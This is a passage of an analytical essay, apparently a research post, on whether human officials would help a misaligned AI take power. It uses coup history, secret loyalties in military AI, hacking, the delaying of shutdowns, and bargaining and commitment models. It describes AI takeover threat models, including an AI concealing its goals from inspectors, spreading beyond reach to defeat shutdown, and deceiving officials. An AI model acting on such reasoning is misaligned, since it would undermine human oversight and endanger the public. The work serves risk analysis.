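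Some coups have needed very few soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Plotters like these still needed a great many other people not to interfere. Governing afterwards takes more cooperation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because too much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country.

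### How machines could end the veto

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in a report that AI could remove this dependence on people. The AI systems it describes surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. A leader with such systems would not have to persuade soldiers to follow him. Strikes and civil disobedience might also become ineffective, because machines could do the strikers' jobs.

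The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if it used computation as efficiently as the human brain. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American worker. The report also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But according to the report, robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

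It describes four ways of getting control of military force without human soldiers:

- A leader has military AI systems built to obey him personally.
- Somebody hides a secret loyalty in the systems before the army deploys them.
- An attacker hacks into systems that the army already uses.
- A leader or company secretly builds a new force with automated factories.

The first three work only if the armed forces have already deployed autonomous weapons, though not every weapon has to be autonomous. In the interview, Davidson says it would be enough for 10 percent of the systems to be secretly loyal to a plotter if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

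The report is about people who use AI to take power, and some of its argument does not apply to a misaligned AI acting for itself. The point about replacing soldiers still applies, because once machines can do soldiers' jobs, soldiers can no longer block a takeover by refusing to take part, whoever controls the machines. The point about hacking also applies, since an AI with strong enough hacking skills would not need an official position or a human accomplice.

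An AI can't argue, as a president can, that military robots should obey it because it is commander in chief. It would need a human with that authority to put it in control, though that could happen by mistake. Davidson describes a president who puts an AI in charge of a robot army because he wrongly believes that it is loyal to him. Even if the president's coup succeeded, he would have laid the groundwork for the AI to take over.

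A secret loyalty resembles a misaligned AI's concealment of its goals, but it would be easier to hide. A conspirator inside an AI company could train a system to pass the tests he knows inspectors will use, while a misaligned AI would have to work out how to pass tests it had never seen. Davidson therefore expects secret loyalties to become feasible earlier. Similarly, a company head who wanted to build a secret army might already own factories and have the legal right to buy what is needed, whereas an AI would have to get control of a company or deceive the people running one.

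Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process, in which no AI has to plan a takeover. They expect governments to automate their armies and police, partly to keep up with rival states. Governments may also prefer AI systems to human officials because systems they can control will not take bribes or build up power bases of their own. But they could not control a misaligned AI. A ruler who used one to replace officers he distrusted would be no safer from betrayal, and he would lose the people who might have refused the AI's orders.

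Davidson also gives a reason to doubt that any single AI could take over an automated army. He expects armed forces to use hundreds of AI systems for different kinds of equipment. Anyone who wanted to seize them would have to keep them all controllable while contractors and military security staff looked for flaws. He raises this as an obstacle for a company planning a coup, but a misaligned AI would face it too.

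### Four kinds of human help

An official can help a challenger with physical force, but also by giving it access to systems and facilities, lending it public legitimacy, or not resisting it. How much an AI needs each kind of help depends on how far machines have taken over military and industrial work. In the table, "after" means that machines can fight, manufacture, make repairs and generate power without people. The entries are judgments, since nobody has seen the later stages.

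| Kind of help | Before automation | During automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical force | Needed to hold territory | Needed wherever machines still depend on crews | Not needed |
| Access to systems and facilities | Needed where hacking fails | Most valuable, because a few people control large automated forces | Needed only for systems that people have kept separate |
| Public legitimacy | Needed to get work and obedience from people | Useful for delaying opposition | Optional |
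| Failure to resist | Needed | Needed | Needed until people can no longer stop the AI |

Before automation, an AI without soldiers could do a lot of damage, but to occupy a city it would have to work through a government, an army or an armed group. It would need fewer people as machines took over, but some jobs would probably last longer than others. An army might automate flying drones years before it automated loading, refueling and repairing them, and mechanics could then do more than pilots to hinder the AI by refusing to work.

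Access includes passwords, keys to a server hall, and the authority to approve a purchase or connect two networks. An AI that could hack most systems would still have trouble reaching a computer with no outside connection, but an insider could quickly give it access. Automation may at first make such insiders more valuable. A general who defects today brings only the soldiers willing to follow him, whereas an official who controls the software of an automated force could hand over the whole force, since no soldiers would have to agree. Automation would therefore reduce the number of people whose help was useful to the AI, but increase how much each of them could deliver.

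People who see a ruler as legitimate will obey without constant supervision. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even collecting taxes depends largely on voluntary compliance. An AI that needed human workers would therefore benefit from the support of a president or company head whose instructions people were used to following. The AI might also be able to fake some public or military support. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell all the officers that a coup has broad military backing. An AI whose machines could do the work and enforce the rules would not depend on public approval, though approval might still make its rule smoother.

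### Why failure to resist matters for longest

Even an AI that could replace soldiers and mechanics with robots would benefit from officials' inaction as long as people had some way of stopping it. An official who could have a data center disconnected might help the AI by leaving it connected. The AI could stop depending on such inaction only by making people's actions useless, for example by spreading to computers they couldn't reach or by physically defending the ones it used.

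This kind of help is also easy to give. Officers who join a coup have to leave their posts and take an obvious risk. The head of an AI company who wants to help an AI may only have to ask for another day of analysis, and afterwards it would be hard to tell whether he was disloyal, frightened or honestly unsure. In the earlier inequality, P is the payoff to a defector if the incumbent survives. P is high for delay because he can say he was being careful. Defection therefore becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of AI victory, provided he expects the AI to treat him better for it.

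He might also delay for reasons unrelated to a reward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if finance, medicine or logistics come to rely on an AI system, shutting it down may cause serious disruption. An organization with the legal authority and physical means to stop the system could hesitate because it had no workable alternative. The paper suggests independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and practice in switching over. These measures would make a shutdown less disruptive, so an honest official would have less reason to delay and a dishonest one would lose an excuse.

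Uncertainty about the attacker could cause delay as well. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research organization RAND, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and RAND assumed that the AI also controlled robots, drones and parts of the water and power supply. Identifying the attacker correctly emerged as a key need. An official who suspects a foreign government may want to keep his own country's AI systems running to defend against it. If one of those systems is the attacker, he will have unintentionally helped it.

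The chance of a shutdown also depends on how many people have to agree to it. Suppose five officials each have a 20 percent chance of failing to act, and their decisions are independent. If any one of them can order a shutdown alone, all five would have to fail to prevent it, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If all five have to agree, a single failure blocks it, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two rules is large for most plausible values.

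To prevent coups, Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve any order to a large group of autonomous weapons. This makes sense for starting an attack, but the same rule for shutdowns would let one disloyal or indecisive official protect a misaligned AI by withholding approval. Forethought also recommends giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that humans control and that does not rely on the AI's judgment. If several people could each use the switch alone, an AI would have a harder time neutralizing it by getting officials to defect, but mistaken shutdowns would be more likely.

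The 0.03 percent figure is probably too optimistic, because officials' decisions are rarely independent. They may read the same intelligence, worry about the same disruption and wait for one another to go first. If they all consult the same AI adviser, as the officers do in Forethought's scenario, a single deception could affect them all.

### The position in late 2026

Armed forces have automated some combat tasks but still depend on people. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defense contractors have built autonomous drones and missiles, along with command software that assigns tasks to drones and suggests to soldiers how to find and strike targets. Contractors have also formed partnerships with leading AI companies. In the war in Ukraine, both armies have used drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch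 to a target, but human crews prepare, launch and resupply them.

The US military also wants AI to help its commanders make sense of data from all its forces and its allies, under a program called CJADC2. Fujimoto and Benz note that plans for an earlier version included nuclear command and control. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, was still recommending a framework to guide the program's investments and measure its progress. This suggests that the military was a long way from having one automated system that an AI could seize.

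Industry depends on people even more heavily. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most of them repeat set tasks in factories that people supply and repair. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Human crews keep data centers supplied with electricity, cooling and replacement parts.

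AI systems have become much more capable of acting alone inside computer networks. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks, and could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. These findings are not evidence that the model tried to take power.

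Anthropic at first let only its own staff and a small group of outside customers use the model. Through Project Glasswing, it then let selected companies use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. The more weaknesses they fix, the more an attacker, human or AI, would need somebody on the inside.

Even so, a system with such skills could probably break into some networks without a human accomplice. Access is therefore the one kind of help, of the four, where there is already some evidence that AI doesn't need willing insiders. An intruder can copy data, steal money or cut off a city's electricity, and these could be useful steps in an attempt to take power. But breaking into computers doesn't give an AI control of territory. It still can't patrol the city or stop a technician from unplugging the machine it runs on.

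### How long physical dependence could last

An AI could depend on human workers for years, and perhaps much longer. A chip factory takes years to build and needs specialized equipment and materials from many countries. Even if an AI quickly designed better robots, it might still have to wait for people to mine the metals, make the parts and install the machines. If it took power too early and the supply chain broke down, its computers would gradually fail and it might have no way to replace them.

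In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (May 2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer reports that he and his colleagues examined how an AI might cause human extinction and found that it would be very difficult. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists the four things he thinks an AI would need: the intention to cause extinction, control of the necessary tools, the ability to win human help while staying hidden, and the ability to operate after society collapsed. Vermeer concluded that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but also that people are already developing these capabilities, even if unintentionally.

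Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI would not have to hurry, because once humans had lost control, they would probably not get it back. This is a reasonable objection to any argument that assumes a quick attack. But the reply does not explain how the AI would keep its hardware running in the meantime. Until robots could do that, the AI would need people to keep working.

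Vermeer's argument is also about extinction, which is harder to achieve than taking power. An AI that controlled a country's government or army could keep the existing staff running the power stations and factories. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a similar dependence over the long run. In its model, an AI population that relies entirely on people to restore it is limited by their survival, but a sufficiently autonomous one can keep growing while humans decline. Physical dependence would therefore give an AI a reason to keep people alive and working, at least for a time, but would not necessarily stop it from taking power.

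Even if an AI needs human labor, it may not need defectors. The staff of a power station might keep working during a takeover because their neighbors need electricity. They would then be supplying the AI too, without having chosen its side or even knowing that there were sides. To veto the takeover by withholding their labor, they would have to find out what was happening, agree to stop, and have a way to cut off the AI without also cutting off the hospitals. A technician who could disconnect one data center would have a much more useful veto than a miner whose copper could be used for anything.

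*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models how much people can gain from this kind of dependence when the AI does not care about them. It defines 1 − θ as the fraction of the AI's output that comes from human cooperation. Competition for human help can increase people's share, but only up to 1 − θ, which falls toward zero as the AI becomes able to do without them.

The model is more useful for workers who provide a steady service than for an official who can do one decisive thing. An official who leaves a data center running for an extra hour adds almost nothing to the AI's output, but the AI might not survive without that hour. During a takeover, it could have good reason to offer him far more than the model's limit, though he would have nothing left to withhold once the hour had passed.

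## What use a victorious AI would have for defectors

An officer who abandons a dictator usually hopes to remain an officer. The next government will still have to defend the country's borders, and new rulers seldom have an army of their own. They also have to collect taxes and run the railways, so they often keep people they distrust.

The Bolsheviks considered the tsar's officers class enemies, but in 1918 they had few other people who could command a regiment. Over the next two years, they brought about 48,000 former tsarist officers into the Red Army, assigned political commissars to watch them, and threatened the families of those who deserted. These officers helped the Bolsheviks win the civil war. By 1930, Soviet academies had trained a new generation of commanders, and the secret police began arresting the former tsarist officers by the thousand.

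A victor that already has an army can be more selective from the start. East Germany's army stayed in barracks in 1989. When the country joined West Germany a year later, about 90,000 East German soldiers came under the command of the West German Bundeswehr, which kept roughly 11,000 of them in the long run and none of the generals or admirals.

### Coup or defection

Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) models how a military's prospects under a new government affect its loyalty to the old one. The guardianship dilemma is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. In the model, a dictator and his military both face a threat from outsiders such as rebels or a mass movement.

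1. The dictator decides what kind of military to have. A professional force fights better, while a hand-picked one is less competent but depends more on him.
2. The military chooses whether to defend him. It has two ways of being disloyal: it can take power itself in a coup, or it can defect and let the outsiders win.
3. If the outsiders win, the military's fate depends on how hostile they are to it and how much use they have for it.

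McMahon and Slantchev argued in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that a strong enemy makes an army more loyal, because officers who staged a coup would then have to fight that enemy themselves. Paine objects that officers can also defect. If they expect to do well under the enemy's rule, they have no need to fight it, either for the dictator or after a coup of their own.

Competent armies have the best chance of surviving a transition, because a new government can use their skills and their officers owe their positions more to training and seniority than to the fallen ruler. A hand-picked army is less useful to a new government and has more reason to fear it. So even a dictator who is not worried about a coup has a problem, because the professional soldiers best able to defend him are also the ones who could most easily keep their careers if he fell.

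A strong challenger makes officers loyal to the regime only if it is also radical, meaning that it threatens the whole elite. Officers then gain nothing by defecting, and a coup would leave them facing the same enemy. Dan Slater's *Ordering Power* (2010) describes something similar in Malaya, where fear of communist insurgency and later of ethnic riots led Malay aristocrats and Chinese businessmen to support a stronger state, though they otherwise had little in common.

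In Tunisia, by contrast, the army's commander, Rachid Ammar, kept his job after President Ben Ali fled in 2011 and soon got a promotion. Iran in 1979 was a mixture of the two. The generals declared the army neutral, and the revolutionaries had four generals shot within the week. But they kept the army itself, and when Iraq invaded the next year, they released imprisoned pilots to fly.

Being useful to the next government can narrow the treatment gap. In the earlier example, an officer who stayed loyal lost his career if the opposition won, at N = −10. Suppose instead that the opposition would keep him even if he stayed loyal, because it badly needs officers, at N = 8. The treatment gap falls from 20.5 to 2.5, and he defects openly only if he gives the opposition at least a 92 percent chance of winning. But the regime's defeat would now leave him only 2 worse off than its survival, so he also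 has little reason to risk his life to prevent it and is likely to do as little as possible and wait.

A misaligned AI with no use for any official would be about as radical as a challenger can be, so Paine's argument implies that officials who understood this should resist it. But they might not understand it in time. In 1958, for example, Fidel Castro was promising to restore Cuba's 1940 constitution, and President Batista's soldiers often surrendered to him with little fighting. After he won, Castro disbanded their army, and his courts had hundreds of Batista's soldiers, policemen and officials shot.

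### What officials can go back to

Officials may also have somewhere to go that does not depend on the new ruler's goodwill. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, argues that whether they do depends on the kind of dictatorship. She classified authoritarian regimes as military, single-party, personalist or mixtures of these, and tested her explanation on data covering 163 regimes.

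In a military regime, most officers care more about keeping the army united than about staying in government. If they disagree, they can return to the barracks and continue their careers. Geddes (2014) notes in *Military Rule* that some armies hand power back within days of overthrowing a civilian government, though many stay and rule.

Members of a ruling party usually have more to lose by leaving office, and rival factions do better if they stick together. But a party can outlive its dictatorship. Successors of the communist parties won elections in Poland in 1993 and Hungary in 1994, only a few years after losing power.

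A personalist ruler's friends and relatives have the worst prospects. Their jobs and wealth come from him, and they seldom have an army or a party to support them, so they tend to stay with him until he is clearly about to fall.

Later work broadly fits this picture. In *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found that military-led regimes end sooner than civilian ones, but last longer when one man has concentrated power in his own hands. Party-led regimes end sooner when one man does this, so a lack of alternatives cannot be the whole explanation.

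An officer can keep his career even if the next government isn't democratic, because a new dictator needs officers too. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, a dataset of 280 autocratic regimes, Geddes, Wright and Frantz find that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another.

An AI victory could remove the institutions that these officials would return to. A general can return to his barracks only if there is still an army, and a politician can run for office again only if the office still has some power. If the AI had no use for armies or parties, even a professional officer would be in much the same position as a personalist ruler's relative, with no career to return to.

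### The posts an AI might need to fill

Many of the people who could help an AI win would have nothing more to offer it afterwards. A security chief might know how to get around the controls on a data center, but this knowledge would be useless to the AI once it had taken the building.

If its machines could not yet do everything, a victorious AI would still need electricians, miners, chip engineers and repair crews. Few of them would have had a chance to defect. The AI would have a reason to keep them working, but keeping them on would not be a reward for defecting.

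Some elites could remain useful as managers of other people. A government that depends on millions of workers also depends on officials who can pay them, settle their disputes and persuade them to keep working. An AI might even prefer officials who had stayed loyal to the old government until the end, because the public would be less likely to regard them as traitors. But these managers would stop being useful once the AI no longer needed the people they managed.

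### Mohseni's bargaining model

Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* offers a way to work out how long an AI that does not care about people would have a reason to provide for them. His model divides one unit of resources between humanity and the AI, and three quantities determine whether both sides can gain from working together:

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. It is 0 if the AI depends on people entirely and 1 if it does not need them.
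- h is the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- k is the share that keeps human labor, institutions and infrastructure working. If humans get less than this, the AI loses their help.

If the AI takes everything and does without people, it produces θ times its maximum output. If it gives humans a share x that is at least k, it produces 1 − x times its maximum. It therefore gains from cooperating only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most it will give up is 1 − θ. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is greater than h. A share that satisfies both sides exists only if

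θ < 1 − max(h, k).

In one of Mohseni's examples, h is a third and k is 0.05, so the limit is two thirds. An AI with θ = 0.5 working alone would produce half its maximum. If it gave humans 40 percent of the resources and kept their help, it would produce 60 percent of its maximum, and both sides would gain.

At θ = 0.8, the AI would give up at most 20 percent, which is less than humans need to live as they did before. They might still accept if the alternative was worse, and they would keep working for less than they used to have. Above θ = 0.95, the AI would lose more by giving them even the 5 percent that keeps them productive than it would gain from their help.

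The condition does not depend on how powerful the AI is. A more capable AI produces more both with and without human help, so the comparison stays the same.

Below the limit, humans can get a good outcome, but they still have to bargain for it. An AI that bargained well could pay them just enough to keep them working. Mohseni considers a hypothetical path where the AI's bargaining power grows with its independence and where humans fall below their earlier standard when θ is only about 0.34. He also tried 16,384 combinations of values. A good bargain was possible in 62 percent of them, but humans got one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

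Technology could make the condition easier to meet. If AI made goods so cheap that people could live as well as before on a tenth of all resources, h would be 0.1 and the limit would rise to 0.9.

Humans could also gain leverage by threatening damage. In May 2003, the American administration in Iraq dissolved the Iraqi army because it planned to build a new one. Some of the dismissed soldiers joined the insurgency, and keeping them on would probably have been cheaper. In Mohseni's model, the most an AI will give up is 1 − θ plus the damage humans can do, measured as a fraction of the AI's output. The same act of sabotage therefore matters less as the AI's output grows.

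### Who gets paid

These results treat humanity as a single party, but a defector would have to bargain for himself. Mohseni shows that an AI's dependence on people in general may bring no benefit to any particular group of them.

Suppose several identical groups can each supply something the AI needs, and it deals with whichever asks for the least. If one group asks for more than it would get without a deal, another can undercut it. This continues until the winning group gets no more than it would have had without a deal, which in the model is less than it had before AI. The result holds even if the AI could produce nothing without what the groups supply.

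A thousand colonels who can each run a military district are in this position, and so is a minister whose deputy knows the job. They could escape it by refusing to make separate deals, as members of a trade union do, but each would be tempted to accept a private offer.

A small group that controls something scarce does much better. In another of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls an input that the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as computing hardware and its supply chain. The elite stays above its earlier standard of living until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI does not care about people at all. To keep its own earlier standard of living, the rest of the population already needs the AI to give human welfare a weight of 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, when θ is 0.5.

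Control of the scarce input does not fully explain this gap. Mohseni also assumed that the elite was better at bargaining and would suffer less in a conflict. When he gave everyone else the same advantages, they needed no care from the AI at θ = 0.5 either. People who are hard to replace would plausibly bargain better, but we can't tell from the example by how much.

It is also unclear which individuals would be in such a group. The head of a company that makes irreplaceable machines probably can't make them himself. The AI could dismiss him and keep the company unless his engineers would stop work for his sake.

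For a while, a victorious AI might have few alternatives to humans for repairs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* considers families of AI systems that share software and data centers, and so may all fail together. If humans choose to restore the ones that have treated them well, natural selection can favor AI that helps people, because helping them improves its chance of being restored. A repair crew would therefore be in a much stronger position than an official with a password, since the AI could need the crew again.

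The insurance is useful only if humans can tell which systems have helped them, and checking takes effort that each person would rather leave to someone else. It also becomes less useful as AI systems learn to restore themselves. The paper finds that once the technology is good enough, selection can favor putting resources into self-repair instead of helping humans. An AI that could plan would have the same reason to make its repair crews unnecessary. Being indispensable might therefore get a defector better terms, but it might also give the AI a reason to find a way to do without him.

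### Thompson's case for restraint

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic about how a victorious AI would treat people. He considers an AI that is far more capable than any human, places no value on human welfare, and wants zinc that humans own. If governments could punish theft, the AI would buy the zinc. Thompson then asks what would restrain it if they could not.

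If several equally strong AIs each control a territory, people can move some of their production to a rival when the local AI takes too much. An AI that wants their future output may therefore take less. This competition would probably help defectors too, since an AI that had defeated human governments but still faced rivals might want allies. But the limit of 1 − θ in Mohseni's model would still apply, and the AIs might collude.

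Even without rivals, the AI might not take everything it could. Thompson borrows an argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a roving bandit takes everything, while one who settles down and rules leaves his subjects enough to make producing more worthwhile, because he will be there to tax it.

Let G be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, L what it can seize in each later period once people have little reason to produce, and T what it could collect in every period by taxing them. G is greater than T, and T is greater than L. If the AI values each period at a fraction d of the one before, taxing is at least as good as seizing when

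T / (1−d) ≥ G + dL / (1−d),

which simplifies to

d(G − L) ≥ G − T.

With invented values of G = 100, T = 30 and L = 10, the AI taxes if d is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expected a successor to replace it next year, or humans to shut it down, might take what it could get now.

In the third case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans could respond by producing only what they need to live on, leaving the AI almost nothing to steal. If it wanted more zinc, it would have to pay in advance. It would do so if it valued the zinc, discounted for the delay, at least as much as what it could get by ignoring humans. Thompson based this case on research into how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits.

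Payment in advance would appeal to a defector because he wouldn't have to rely on the AI's gratitude. But Thompson's game ends once the humans deliver, so the AI never has a chance to take the payment back. The humans' threat also depends on them limiting production together. If each village can sell separately, competition may weaken the threat, as it does for Mohseni's interchangeable suppliers.

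### Whether human output would stay valuable

Thompson and Mohseni both assume an AI that does not care about people, but they disagree about whether it would keep wanting what people produce.

Thompson's result depends on T being greater than L, meaning the AI gets more by taxing people than by living off what it has seized. If the AI could use their land, mines and power stations more productively than they could, L would be greater than T. Seizing everything would then bring in more than taxation in the first period and every later one, so the AI would do better to seize everything however patient it was.

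He expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI were better than people at mining zinc, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering. It would then gain by leaving the mining to people, just as a surgeon who types well may still employ a typist.

Mohseni replies that this shows only that θ is less than 1. Human help must also be worth more to the AI than the resources it gives up to get it. Humans need land, food and energy, just as a typist needs a salary. He cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who is generally optimistic about comparative advantage but makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned into more computing. The energy that keeps people alive might then be worth more to the AI than any work they could do. American farmers stopped keeping most of their horses and mules once they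 had tractors, even though the animals could still pull a plow.

Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient AI and suggests that humans could pay it to stop doing things that hurt them, such as polluting. But an AI that wanted nothing from people would be very hard to bribe.

Thompson's assumption is more plausible for the first years after a takeover, when the AI might still depend on mines and factories run by people. Mohseni's model also allows for such a period. The period would end when machines could maintain themselves and their supply chains at a lower cost than people could, and nobody knows when that would happen.

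Even if Thompson is right, his argument gives little reason to expect special treatment for defectors. A ruler that wants zinc will protect the people who mine it, whichever side they were on. This would improve everyone's prospects after an AI victory without giving officials much reason to help bring it about.

### A post, a temporary post or a pension

What an AI could offer a defector therefore depends mainly on how far automation had gone when the AI won. The stages below are the same as in the earlier table, and the entries are again judgments.

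| Stage | What the AI would still need from people | What it could offer a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | Most physical work, and officials to organize it | A post, though loyal officials with the same skills could expect one too |
| During automation | Repairs, some scarce supplies, and managers for the remaining workers | A temporary post, on better terms for people it could not easily replace |
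| After automation | Nothing | A pension |

In the first stage, the AI's offer would be much like a human challenger's. The AI would probably rule through a human government, which would need ministers and generals as any government does.

A temporary post is worth less to an official than a permanent one, but it may still be enough to make him defect. The officer in the earlier example would defect at a 59 percent chance of victory for a post worth 15. Suppose he expects to live another 20 years, the post would last for three of them, and the AI would then leave him alone with nothing, which he values at 0. Averaged over the 20 years, the offer is worth 2.25. His treatment gap falls from 20.5 to about 11.6, and he needs a 72 percent chance of victory. If he expected to live only another five years, the same post would be worth 9 and he would need about a 65 percent chance. Senior officials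 are often old, so an AI might not need to offer them much.

Unlike a post, a pension would give the AI nothing in return. The AI could easily afford to keep a few hundred former officials in comfort, but in Mohseni's model even a small payment is a loss to an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them. Human governments have sometimes made such bargains with elites they no longer needed. After independence in 1947, India's princes gave up their states in exchange for annual payments called privy purses, which Parliament abolished in 1971.

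## Whether an AI's promises of reward can be believed

India's constitution guaranteed the princes' payments, so Parliament had to amend the constitution to end them. By then the princes had given up their armies and territory and had little left to bargain with. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a promise is hard to believe because the party making it will later have the power and a reason to break it.

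Human challengers have this problem too. In October 1920, the Bolsheviks allied with Nestor Makhno, whose anarchist army controlled part of southern Ukraine, against the White general Pyotr Wrangel. Makhno's men helped the Red Army storm the Crimea in November. Less than two weeks after Wrangel's army sailed away, the Red Army attacked its anarchist allies and shot several of their commanders. The Bolsheviks no longer needed Makhno, and he had no way to hold them to the agreement.

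Yet challengers do find supporters, so some of their promises must be believable. Two theories of how rulers gain and keep support help explain why, but both depend on things a victorious AI might lack.

### Selectorate theory

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone who has some chance of helping to choose the leader. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee.

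In the simple version in the lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a leader and a challenger each propose how to spend the government's budget, and the leader falls if even one member of his coalition prefers the challenger. The leader's supporters know they will keep their places if he survives. The challenger can't commit to who will be in his coalition, so everyone in the selectorate has the same chance of a place in it.

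Suppose the budget is 1,000 units, the winning coalition has 10 members, and 1,000 people are eligible to join it. If the challenger spends everything on his coalition, a place in it is worth 1,000/10 = 100. But each person has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of holding a place, so his offer is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1. The leader can keep his ten supporters by paying each of them slightly more than 1, which leaves him nearly 990 units.

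The challenger can partly avoid the problem by promising something that benefits everyone. Suppose a public good costs 500 units and is worth 1 unit to each person. If the challenger provides it and spends the remaining 500 on his coalition, his offer is worth 1 + 500/1,000 = 1.5. The leader can still beat this cheaply by paying each supporter slightly more than 1.5 and providing no public good. An AI could make a similar promise, such as to cure diseases, but loyal officials would benefit as much as defectors, so the promise wouldn't reward anyone for defecting. It might still make people less afraid of an AI victory.

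In the full theory, the game repeats. A challenger can pay the people who bring him to power one time, but he can't commit to keeping them in his coalition afterwards. Once in office, he learns which members of the selectorate suit him best and forms his lasting coalition from them. A defector therefore gives up a secure place in the current coalition for one large payment and a small chance of further payments.

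A stripped-down calculation shows how much the single payment matters. Let everyone value each period at 0.9 of the one before, and let x be what the leader pays each supporter in every period. The challenger can pay 100 at once, after which a defector has a 1 percent chance in each period of a place worth x. The leader keeps his supporters if

x / 0.1 ≥ 100 + 0.01 × 0.9x / 0.1,

so x must be at least about 10.1. The leader now has to pay about ten times as much as when the challenger couldn't promise anyone a place at all.

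All of this assumes that the winner needs a coalition, so that somebody will get the 100. An AI that could do everything with machines would have a winning coalition of zero, and an official wouldn't have even one chance in a hundred of a place in it. If the AI still needed some people, they might not be the ones who had helped it win. The theory also assumes that the challenger makes the single payment he promised, but an AI that had already won could withhold that too.

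### Myerson's court

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a ruler who has won will pay his supporters only if they can bring him down.

In his model, an island yields an income to whoever rules it. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler needs captains to fight each one. A captain would rather not fight, but he does because he expects to be paid for as long as his leader stays in power. But the ruler doesn't need his captains between battles, so he is tempted to keep the money he promised them.

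In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year (taking a year as the unit of time), a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. Everyone discounts the future at a rate of 0.05 a year. If both sides have 30 captains, the ruler has an even chance in each battle. The lowest pay for which a captain will fight is

5 × (0.05 + 0.2) / 0.5 = 2.5 a year,

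where 0.2 is the expected number of challengers a year. Thirty captains cost the ruler 75 a year and leave him 15.

If he keeps paying them, his expected future income is worth 15 / (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100. If he stops, he gets the whole 90 a year until the next challenger removes him, which is worth 90 / 0.25 = 360. He would do better by cheating, and the captains can work this out in advance, so they have no reason to fight for him.

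What happens next depends on how the captains can respond to cheating. Myerson compares three kinds of ruler:

- An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, only that captain stops supporting him.
- A ruler with a weak court has captains who talk to one another. If he cheats one, none of them will fight for him in the next battle, but he enjoys the income until then.
- A ruler with a strong court faces a challenge as soon as the captains lose confidence in him, so he falls at once.

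Only the strong court reduces the value of cheating from 360 to zero, so it is worthwhile for the ruler to keep paying. With these numbers, an absolute ruler can't credibly recruit anyone against rivals who have more than about 12 captains. The limit rises to about 16 with a weak court and about 38 with a strong one. A leader who wants to win power therefore gains by creating a body that could later remove him. Myerson thinks princes' courts partly served this purpose, since a courtier's unexpected absence could warn the others that something was wrong.

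A victorious AI would not need captains for the next battle if it had machines to fight for it, and there might never be another battle with humans. This would make its promises less credible even if its supporters could all compare notes. Myerson shows that a ruler with a weak court can credibly pay his supporters at most a fraction

pλ / (δ + λ)

of his income, where p is his chance of winning a battle, λ is the expected number of challenges a year and δ is the discount rate. In the example, the limit is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.25, or 40 percent. If challengers arrived only once a century, it would be about 8 percent, and it falls to zero as challenges stop altogether.

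An AI that needed human help to win would have the same reason as Myerson's leader to set up a strong court. It might, for example, let a group of officials control the power supply to its data centers. But its promises would be believable only if the group could still stop it after it had built other data centers and robots to guard them. The AI would have a strong reason to end its dependence on the officials, and they probably could not prevent it.

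Myerson points out that a court has to control whom the ruler recruits, because a ruler who can always find new supporters has no incentive to pay the old ones. That control wouldn't constrain an AI that could replace its supporters with copies of itself, because it wouldn't have to recruit anybody.

### Benin and Togo

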